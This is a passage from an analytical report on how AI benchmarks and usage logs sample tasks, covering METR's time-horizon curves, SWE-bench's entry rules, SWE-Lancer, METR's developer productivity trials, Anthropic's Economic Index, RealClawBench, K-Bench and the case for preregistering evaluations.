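Mertens and colleagues offer a theory that would explain a real difference in slope. Suppose a task depends on a chain of critical steps, where one fatal error ruins the result. If the chain gets much longer as tasks get longer, success falls steeply with length. The curve stays flat if longer tasks mostly add pieces side by side, such as more slides or paragraphs, because the chain then hardly grows.

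METR's definition of a task excludes work that people could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is a chain of dependent steps, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. O\*NET doesn't exclude divisible work, and many of its long tasks probably split easily. If so, both curves could be accurate for their own task populations, and METR's would be a poor guide to most office work.

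Some evidence from real projects supports this. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's January post says the reason is still unclear. The Remote Labor Index required real files, so short text prompts cannot be the only cause of a flat curve. GDPval's falling win rates are evidence against it. But GDPval compares each answer with an expert's work, and an expert who spends two days on a task may produce work that is harder to beat, so win rates could fall even if the model doesn't fail more often.

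### Human ratings and automatic scoring

METR's automatic scoring checks for specific results, so work that is nearly right usually fails, while a survey rater can accept an answer with a small flaw. But human judgement is not always more lenient. When METR graded agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. These points mostly concern the level of success, and METR's finding does not show whether grading whole pieces of work would also change the slope.

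With a pass-or-fail outcome, random rating errors pull every success rate towards 50% and flatten the curve, although Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to have little effect on their estimates. Only one worker seems to have rated each instance, so the data contain no measure of agreement between raters. On GDPval, the agreement between expert graders implied an error rate of about 18%. If the survey's raters wrongly passed or failed 18% of answers, the true slope would be about −0.45 instead of the estimated −0.27. GDPval's graders made a different kind of judgement, so the survey's error rate could be higher or lower.

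### Noisy task lengths

Errors in the duration estimates also flatten the curve. Raters had to estimate how long a hypothetical task would take, so some one-hour tasks will have been grouped with ten-hour ones and vice versa. This makes short and long tasks look more alike than they are.

Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether noise could explain the difference in slope. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the reported durations and refitted the curve. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. They consider an error that large implausible and conclude that noise may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

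The test probably overstates how large the errors must be to flatten the slope. It treats the reported durations as correct and adds noise to them, but the concern is that they already contain noise. In the real data, the task at the 90th percentile takes 50 times as long as the one at the 10th, and the added errors would raise this ratio to nearly 2,000. If the errors are instead part of the spread that the raters reported, errors that are typically a factor of about 2.4 would be enough to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27. This is a rough calculation that assumes durations and errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

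An error of this size is plausible. METR compared its estimates of task length with measured times and found that 80% were within a factor of four, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Workers judging a 150-word scenario are unlikely to do much better. If their errors match METR's, the survey's true slope is about −0.5.

Noise can hardly explain the whole difference, though. For noise alone to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, the true durations at the 10th and 90th percentiles would have to differ by a factor of only seven, which is hard to believe of tasks that range from writing restaurant bills to designing a leadership programme. If both the durations and the ratings contain errors of the sizes assumed here, the true slope would be about −0.85. This is much nearer to the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues calculated for METR, but still less than half of METR's own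 average of about 2.

METR's curves are also flatter than they would be with perfect data. METR finds that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which lowers the slope of the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The human times that METR uses are also noisy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that they come from a small and biased group of testers. If those testers are all slower than typical professionals by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the slope is unaffected.

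### What the controls and the screening change

The curve stays flat in the other checks that Mertens and colleagues ran. The slope is −0.24 with controls for the raters' age, education, income and other characteristics, −0.25 when they also allow for differences between models, and −0.17 when they compare tasks only within the same occupation. These checks make it unlikely that the mix of raters or models produced the flat curve, but they are less informative about noise. Comparing tasks within an occupation removes the real differences in length between occupations but none of the errors in individual reports, so noise would also push the slope from −0.25 towards zero.

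The order in which raters saw the models' answers mattered slightly. The slope was −0.36 in the first part of the survey, when the order was fixed, and −0.24 after Mertens and colleagues randomised it.

None of these checks covers the tasks that GPT-4 screened out or that GPT-5 could not turn into a self-contained prompt. Including those tasks would almost certainly lower the overall success rate, but the effect on the slope depends on their length. If they are mainly long tasks that depend on many files and people, the curve would be steeper, whereas if they are mainly short physical tasks, such as fitting a part, success would fall at the short end and the curve would be even flatter.

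The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the survey also differs from METR's suite in prompt length, what the model can deliver, who grades the work and how task durations are determined. Researchers could separate these effects by taking a few hundred O\*NET tasks from the survey's list, timing professionals as they do them with real files, and giving agents the same files. A slope that stayed near −0.3 would show that METR's choice of tasks makes its curve steep, while a slope near −2 would show that the survey's format makes its curve shallow.

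METR now also separates kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's measurements in November 2026. The suite now includes much longer tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on another outlet's account. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but no model reached the required standard on work that depends on judgement.

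## Software work taken from real repositories, job postings and developers' own lists

Software has more AI tests than any other field, and researchers have taken many of the tasks from bug reports in public code repositories, paid job postings and developers' own to-do lists. Different people decide what enters each of these sampling frames, so each leaves out different parts of a programmer's work.

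### Which repository issues become test tasks

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. An *issue* there is a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and may *merge* (add to the project). SWE-bench, which the audit of agent benchmarks also covered, builds its tasks from issues that somebody has already fixed. A model gets the issue and the code from before the fix. The tester then runs the project's tests on the model's version.

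Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages and collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects. They kept 2,294 of them, or 2.5%. To survive, a pull request had to meet these conditions:

- The maintainers had merged it.
- Its text or commit messages linked it to an issue, with a phrase such as "fixes #24".
- It changed at least one test file.
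- The code installed and ran, and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.
- The tests did not call a function that the fix itself had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue.

None of these rules depends on whether a model can solve the task, so this is not adversarial filtering, but the rules still favour a certain kind of work. Requiring a merged fix drops every problem that nobody solved. Requiring a linked issue drops maintenance done without a ticket, and requiring tests drops most design and documentation work. The rule about new functions probably removes many new features. The remaining tasks have a written description and a result that a computer can check, and are probably easier for models than the excluded work.

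The tasks are also small. The original developers' fixes changed 33 lines on average. OpenAI later had 93 professional developers review a random 1,699 of the tasks and remove those with vague issues or unfair tests, leaving the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This made the scores more trustworthy, but it also removed vague issues of the kind maintainers ordinarily handle. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), people estimated that 91% of the 500 tasks would take a developer less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours.

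### How a few projects come to dominate

SWE-bench's rules don't limit how many tasks one project can supply. A project whose developers routinely link each fix to a ticket and add a test will therefore supply far more tasks than an equally busy project whose developers do this less often.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared two groups of SWE-bench tasks, and their figures imply that between 191 and 238 of Verified's 500 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. They measure concentration with the effective number of repositories:

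N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of tasks from repository *i*. Twelve repositories with equal shares would give 12. With at least 38% of the tasks from Django, Verified's figure cannot be higher than about 5.5.

This matters because models do better on some projects than on others. Jimenez and colleagues found that all the models they tested showed similar differences between repositories. One possible reason is that 32% of the issues from matplotlib, a charting library, contain images, compared with 2% overall. Suppose a model solves 80% of Django tasks and 60% of the others (both rates are invented), and Django supplies 40% of the tasks. The model's score is 68%, but it would be 62% if each of the 12 projects counted equally. Neither weighting matches any known distribution of programming work.

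Later benchmarks draw on many more projects. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists SWE-bench-Live with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories and SWE-Bench++ with 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories in 11 programming languages. This should largely solve the concentration problem, but the entry rules have hardly changed. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) still requires a merged fix, an explicitly linked issue and changed tests. It also requires a codebase of more than 10,000 lines and signs of popularity, such as more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

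### RealSWE: the tasks kept and the tasks dropped

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE, released in August 2026, to test how much coding agents depend on the detailed writing in GitHub issues. They compared SWE-bench tasks with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents, taken from the public SWE-chat dataset. In 88% of the real requests, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues.

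They then rewrote benchmark issues as short, casual requests. They started with the 500 tasks of Verified and 729 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that includes larger projects. They kept only issues that contained every type of information, so that they could add or remove any of it. A bug report had to include the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and additional information. A feature request needed only the problem, a motivation and additional information. They filled in a missing environment for 101 bug reports, after which 403 tasks qualified. A quality check then removed 22 of these.

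Kim and colleagues compared the 381 tasks they kept with the 848 they dropped, a comparison few benchmark builders make. The solve rates are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on the original issues. The shares of feature requests are calculated from Kim and colleagues' counts.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 381 | 848 |
| Solve rate | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Lines changed in the original fix, mean | 134 | 94 |
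| Lines changed in the original fix, median | 62 | 38 |
| Repositories | 21 | 23 |
| Effective number of repositories | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| Feature requests | 49.6% | 23.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the selection did not bias the benchmark, because the kept tasks are not easier, smaller or more concentrated in a few projects. But the kept tasks are harder, so the score is biased if read as a success rate for the whole pool. DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 60.2% of all 1,229 tasks, so the selection alone lowered its score by 6.3 points. Feature requests account for about two of those points, because they are harder than bug fixes and Kim and colleagues kept 49% of them but only 23% of bug fixes. The difference is probably because a feature request needed fewer types of information to qualify.

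The selection effect is almost as large as the effect of short requests, which RealSWE was built to measure. Across seven models, the short requests lowered the solve rate by 6.4 points on average, with drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0. This comparison is sound because every model did the same 381 tasks in both versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 45.9% of tasks on RealSWE and 60.2% on the full pool, but the short requests caused only eight points of that 14-point gap, and the rest came from the selection of tasks.

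The size of the drop also depends on the mix of tasks. Solve rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. With the full pool's mix, the average drop would be 7.4 points instead of 6.4. But every kept issue was unusually complete, so shortening it removed a lot, and the drop would probably be smaller on issues that were short to begin with.

Kim and colleagues also found that, for bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by eight points on average, while removing the reproduction steps, environment and additional information together lowered them by 1.8. Only 5% of the real bug requests stated the desired behaviour. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

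Short requests also changed the models' ranking, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. The seven models did not include the strongest ones of August 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a user wants. Each agent also got only one message, whereas a real user can answer questions or complain about the first attempt.

### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

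A task can come from a real repository and still be graded unrealistically. SWE-bench counts a task as solved if the tests pass, but a maintainer also considers whether the change breaks something else and whether others can read the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

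Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that slightly under 60% of the AI patches passed the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the patches, or about a third after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

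The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. With a 13-point margin of error on the baseline, the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, which would still be large.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR does not claim that these results show the best the models could do. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for late-2026 models. There is weak evidence that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores between 2024 and 2025, but the difference mostly disappears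 when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release.

The gap is a grading error rather than selection bias, but the grading method limits the sampling frame. SWE-bench can only use issues whose fix came with tests, because it has no other way to check the work. A tester who paid maintainers to review patches could include issues without tests, but the reviews would take many hours of expert time for each model.

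### SWE-Lancer: one client's paid jobs

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks. Some tasks ask the model to write code, from minor bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000. In the managerial tasks, the model picks the best of several technical proposals and scores if it makes the same choice as the hiring manager.

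Experienced engineers checked the tests for the coding tasks three times. The tests are end-to-end, meaning they check whether the finished software works for a user. A tester can write one for almost any job that changes what users see, so this sampling frame, unlike SWE-bench's, does not depend on the original developer's testing habits.

SWE-Lancer's sampling frame is also narrow because its jobs come from a single client. Expensify, which makes expense-report software, posts work on its open-source app to Upwork. The Remote Labor Index uses the same marketplace but covers 23 categories of work, whereas SWE-Lancer's tasks share one codebase and one set of conventions. Expensify also decided which work to give to outsiders. Companies tend to outsource work that they can describe in a posting and separate from other work, so the jobs probably exclude much of what Expensify's own engineers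 do.

Like the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Lancer reports both how many tasks a model solved and how much it would have earned. The $32,000 feature makes up about 3% of the possible earnings but 0.07% of the tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones, earning an estimated $403,000, about 40% of the total value. The managerial tasks are easier to get right by luck, since a random guess among four proposals would succeed a quarter of the time. These results are weak evidence about current models. Price weighting may not have changed the 2025 scores much, since price did not correlate with success.

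Payouts measure economic value better than a count of tickets does, because a client paid those amounts for the work. But the 40% covers only one company's outsourced jobs at the prices it paid, so it is not an estimate of how much freelance programming a model could take over.

### METR's trial: tasks that developers listed themselves

SWE-bench and SWE-Lancer test an AI working alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI helps people work faster. The 16 developers in the trial earned $150 an hour and had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code.

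Each developer first listed real issues that they intended to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. Because the developers listed the issues before knowing the assignments, they could not pick easy tasks for one condition and hard ones for the other, so the two groups of tasks differ only by chance. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took.

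Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining error. The forecast corrects for chance differences in difficulty. β measures the effect of AI, and a value of 0.174 means 19% more time, which is what they found. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Without the correction, the difference would have been 34%, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly longer.

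The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks on the lists, but it doesn't make the lists representative of programming, or even of these developers' own work. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to split any issue that would take more than two hours, and one participant described the resulting list as "the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end". Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs were not on the lists. The participants also knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they had a lot of experience with. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying their finding to new projects or unfamiliar code.

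More troublingly, some tasks may have been missing because developers chose not to submit them. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, on which AI might have helped more.

If other participants did the same, the 19% slowdown is too pessimistic an estimate for all their work. Suppose AI would have saved 40% of the time on the tasks they held back (an invented figure). If those tasks made up about a third of their working hours, the overall effect would be zero. Nobody recorded how much work the developers held back, so the size of this bias is unknown.

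### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). It also said the data were unreliable, mainly because of selection.

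Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

The coin flip cannot repair this. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, or 21.5% overall. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, a trial on the remaining 80 would correctly find a saving of about 12% for those tasks, a little over half the saving across all 100.

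Even a sample made up entirely of real work has selection bias if developers leave out tasks they don't want to risk doing without AI. The bias makes AI look worse than it is, and it grows as the tools improve, because developers then have more to lose from being randomly assigned to work without them.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a separate problem because it happens after the coin flip and makes the two groups of tasks different. If developers mostly abandon the tasks that are slow by hand, those tasks drop out of the comparison and AI again looks less useful. There was little of this in the 2025 trial, where developers who finished every assigned issue were slowed down by 21%, close to the overall 19%.

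METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI, but how far they fall below the true benefit is guesswork. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and raises the overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by assuming large benefits for the missing tasks and developers. The assumed values are deliberately high, to explore the effect of selection, and 20% is not meant as a best guess. METR's impression from talking to participants is that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Such impressions are weak evidence, because developers in the first trial thought they were faster when they were slower.

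METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Giving every developer the same tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the researchers would then decide what counts as software work. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people who rely on AI would agree to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to submit everything, though probably only for a week or two of work.

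### Which frame suits which question

Repository issues are the best source for measuring how often an agent can fix a reported bug by itself. They are plentiful, and new ones appear every day. To estimate the success rate for a particular company, a tester should randomly sample that company's closed tickets, including those without tests, and have its engineers review the results. A SWE-bench score is a poor substitute because many of the benchmark's tasks come from Django, its bug reports are unusually complete, and its standard for passing is lower than most maintainers'. The score is more useful for ranking models, although RealSWE suggests that close rankings can change when the requests are shorter.

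Paid postings suit questions about money, such as how much of a company's outsourcing budget goes to tasks AI could do. The prices come from real transactions, so the tester doesn't have to guess what a task is worth. Results from one client's jobs apply only to that client, and a more general estimate would need jobs from many clients.

To find out whether AI makes developers faster, researchers need to take tasks from the developers' own lists and randomly assign them to be done with or without AI. Solve rates and payouts don't measure this, because an agent that solves half of all issues can still waste its user's time on the other half. But the method now works worst for the people who use AI most. Researchers could ask developers to log every task they start, including those they refuse to submit, and forecast how much AI would help with each. Forecasts are unreliable, but the log would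 at least show how many tasks are missing from the study and whether developers expected AI to help more with those tasks.

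## Samples taken from logs of AI use

The developers in METR's trials chose which of their tasks to submit. People who use a chatbot or a coding agent make a similar choice with every request, and the companies that run these systems log the results. A company can list every conversation in its log and draw some at random, which makes the log a good sampling frame in one respect. But the sample then represents what people ask AI to do, which is not the same as the work they have to do.

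### How Anthropic samples conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations at random from Claude.ai, its consumer service, between 13 and 20 November 2025. It drew another million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Frequent users count more because the unit is the conversation, although Anthropic reports that sampling by user gives much the same results. An API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

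Anthropic has a Claude model (Sonnet 4.5) classify the transcripts to protect users' privacy. The model matches each conversation to an O\*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors. It also answers a fixed set of questions, including whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, how long a competent professional would need without AI, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic averages the answers for each O\*NET task. It does not publish results for groups with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, and its analysis of success by task length uses only tasks with at least 100 conversations.

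To check these answers, Anthropic had a researcher compare them with human ratings on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. The API checks used internal and synthetic data. Neither source fully represents real traffic. For some measures, including success, answers to a simple question matched the human ratings better than answers to an elaborate one. Anthropic claims only that the measures are "directionally accurate", so differences between groups of tasks are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

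The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) again used a single week, 5 to 12 February. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day, and the results show why a single week can mislead. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

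### What the logged mix represents

The mix of tasks in the logs differs from the mix of tasks people do at work. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records in the January edition, compared with 3.4% of US jobs. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of the conversations. Only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work. The second-largest category, education, is mostly help with coursework and preparation of teaching materials, so a student's homework can be counted as part of a teacher's job.

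A conversation's subject is also weak evidence of who is asking. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers apparently use Claude mainly for other things.

Even within one profession, a task's share of logged AI use can differ from its share of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it.

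Reweighting logged tasks by employment or working time would correct the mix of tasks, but each task's success rate would still come only from the cases users chose to bring to the AI.

### Success by kind of use and by length

Anthropic's January figures show large differences between kinds of use:

| Kind of use | Success rate, as judged by Claude |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai, all conversations | 67% |
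| API, all records | 49% |
| Claude.ai, everyday personal tasks | 78% |
| Claude.ai, software development | 61% |
| Claude.ai, tasks needing less than a high-school education | 70% |
| Claude.ai, college-level tasks | 66% |

The 18-point gap between Claude.ai and the API may partly arise because users can clarify and correct during a conversation. The format of the records probably widens the gap, because a failed reply that is fixed in the next turn counts as a failure in the API sample but as part of a success on Claude.ai.

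Success rates also fall as tasks get longer. In the API data, they drop from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, they fall far more slowly. The table compares the task lengths at which success falls to 50%.

| Source of tasks | Who chooses the tasks | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR | About 2 hours |
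| Anthropic's API records | Business customers | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai conversations | Individual users | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |
| MIT survey, 41 models | Researchers, from O\*NET | About 100 hours |

The API slope is between those of the survey and METR's suite. The fall from 60% to 45% is a drop of about 0.6 in log-odds. If the two groups differ about tenfold in length, the slope is roughly twice the survey's and a third of METR's. This comparison is rough because Anthropic fits its line to averages for whole O\*NET tasks, which hide the variation within each task. Anthropic gives the example of "debugging", which can mean correcting one function or reworking an entire codebase. The same model also estimates length and success from the same transcript, so its errors in the two may be related.

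### How users' choices raise the success rate

Anthropic names selection as a basic difference between its usage logs and METR's test, which gives every model a fixed set of tasks. Users avoid tasks they expect the AI to fail, so the success rate in the logs can be higher than it would be across all their work.

Suppose a model can do 500 of a population of 1,000 tasks. Users bring 90% of the tasks it can do and 20% of those it cannot. The log then contains 450 successes and 100 failures, so a true success rate of 50% appears as 82%. The general rule is

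odds of success in the log = true odds × (a / b)

where *a* is the share of doable tasks that users bring, *b* is the share of the others, and the odds are successes divided by failures. In the example, *a*/*b* is 4.5. The same choices affect other true success rates as follows:

| True success rate | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 95% |

If users are 4.5 times as likely to bring a model a task it can do as one it can't, logs of their use can make the model's abilities look more even than they are. A gap between 20% and 80% success on two kinds of work would shrink from 60 points to 42. The logs can also understate progress, because a model that improved from 50% to 80% would gain only 13 points. At the same ratio, the 67% success rate logged on Claude.ai would correspond to a true rate of about 31%, but nobody has measured the ratio. If users were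 poor judges of what the model can do and brought 60% of the doable tasks and 50% of the others, a true rate of 50% would appear as 55%.

Selection can make time horizons look much longer than they are. With a ratio of 4.5 at every task length and METR's average slope, a true horizon of two hours would appear as about 11 hours. But a constant ratio raises the curve without flattening it, so it cannot explain why the slope in the logs is shallower than METR's. Selection could explain the shallower slope if users were choosier about long tasks, which is plausible because long tasks take more effort to set up. The logs also contain different kinds of task from METR's suite.

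Users also learn from failures. A worker might have ten tasks each week, five of which the AI does well and five badly. The success rate in the log is 50% in the first week. If the worker then stops bringing the five tasks the AI does badly, the rate rises to 100% in the second week, although the AI has not changed.

Breaking up long tasks has a similar effect. A user might split a ten-hour project into ten one-hour conversations, each with an 80% chance of success, and redo the ones that fail. The log would contain only one-hour tasks, with an 80% success rate. If the steps were independent, an agent that had to get all ten right without help would succeed 11% of the time. In the June data from Anthropic, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt.

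Users' choices can also lower the success rate in the logs. People may do easy tasks themselves and bring only the ones they find hard. The tasks in Claude's logs require an estimated 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks in the economy as a whole. A user who retries a failed request in a new conversation may also add a second failure to the log. When a better model comes out, users may bring it harder versions of the same tasks, so the logged success rate may not rise.

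These biases matter most when logged success rates are used to make estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying the time saved on each task by the task's success rate lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data. If users bring mostly the easier cases of each task, the correction is too small.

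### Tests built from logged requests

A tester can take requests from a log and give the same ones to every model. The sample still contains only requests that people chose to send to an AI, but the comparison between models is fairer because users can't adapt their requests to each one.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, built such a test from logs of OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents edit files and run commands. The users were employees of a single organisation. The researchers drew candidates in proportion to how common each type of task was, with a minimum number for rare types, but the sessions also had to pass several filters:

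| Stage | Sessions or tasks left |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| After removing automated messages | 40,713 |
| After removing duplicates, unclear requests and those with secrets | 6,995 |
| After removing failed or unclear sessions with no checkable result | 5,260 |
| Drafted as test tasks | 414 |
| Final test | 281 |

For each remaining task, the researchers rebuilt the user's files, rewrote the request so that it made sense by itself, and wrote a program to check the result. They removed tasks that needed subjective judgement.

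Lv and colleagues argue that the filtering preserved the original mix. They compared the final test with the 76,155 sessions on task type, number of user turns, number of tools and number of tool calls, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was below 0.05 on all four. This is good evidence that the filtering preserved the mix of those features, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks are as hard as the dropped tasks of the same type. Dropping failed sessions probably made the test easier. If the best model could solve only a hypothetical 30% of the quarter of sessions dropped at that stage, including them would lower its score from 65.8% to about 57%.

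Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.8%, the highest of the 14 models. GPT-5.5 scored 65.0%, and the lowest score was 42.7%. Opus 4.7's scores were fairly even across types of task, from 59% for fixing code to 70% for building projects. Each model had ten minutes per task. The three models that now lead GDPval-AA were not among the 14.

K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists, built *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) from its own user sessions. *K-Bench* drew 200 of roughly 18,000 sessions uniformly at random, which makes it a true probability sample of the log. It used each session's first message word for word, with its attachments, and included tasks without checkable answers. Some models refuse certain requests for safety reasons, so it kept only the 178 sessions that ran to completion on all nine models.

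Of the 178 tasks, 12.4% were not solved by any model. That figure would be 22% if all 22 dropped sessions were also unsolvable, and 11% if other models could have done all of them. Three AI judges scored the work out of 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept it with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues trust the judges' ranking of the models more than the scores, and treat first place as undecided.

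### Realism against outside checking

Logs preserve features of real work that test writers tend to leave out. In K-Bench, 70% of the requests came with files, and the shortest quarter of the messages had a median length of 96 bytes, about one sentence. Logs also reflect changes in use. Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 40% in March 2025 to 34% that November, a shift that a test written in March would have missed.

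Privacy makes this realism hard to check. K-Dense keeps its verbatim requests private, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. Lv and colleagues release their tasks, but only as rewritten requests with sanitised files. Outside researchers can use Anthropic's published averages but cannot read the conversations behind them. The 15-conversation cut-off also removes rare tasks from the data. The January sample includes over 3,000 of the roughly 20,000 tasks in the O\*NET database.

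Using a model to judge success adds an error of unknown size. In tests by Lv and colleagues, an AI judge given only an agent's final answer agreed with human verdicts on 32% of tasks, while one also given records of the agent's actions agreed on 82%. The Economic Index classifier is given the whole conversation, which should help, but it cannot tell whether a spreadsheet formula worked after the user pasted it in. *UXBench* (2026) uses user feedback instead of a model's judgment, with 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions. However, users can be pleased with wrong answers.

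## Preregistered evaluation protocols

A random sample can still produce a biased score if the tester makes choices after seeing the results. K-Bench, for example, dropped every session that at least one of its models did not complete. That rule is reasonable, but a tester choosing among several reasonable rules could pick the one that favours a particular model. In *preregistration*, the tester publishes the tasks, settings and planned analysis with a timestamp before seeing any results, which removes this freedom.

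Preregistration comes from clinical trials and spread to psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

### What to fix in advance

Each commitment blocks a different way of choosing by results:

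| Commitment | What the tester writes down | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task source and exclusions | The frame, the method of drawing tasks, and the grounds for dropping one | Dropping tasks after seeing who solves them |
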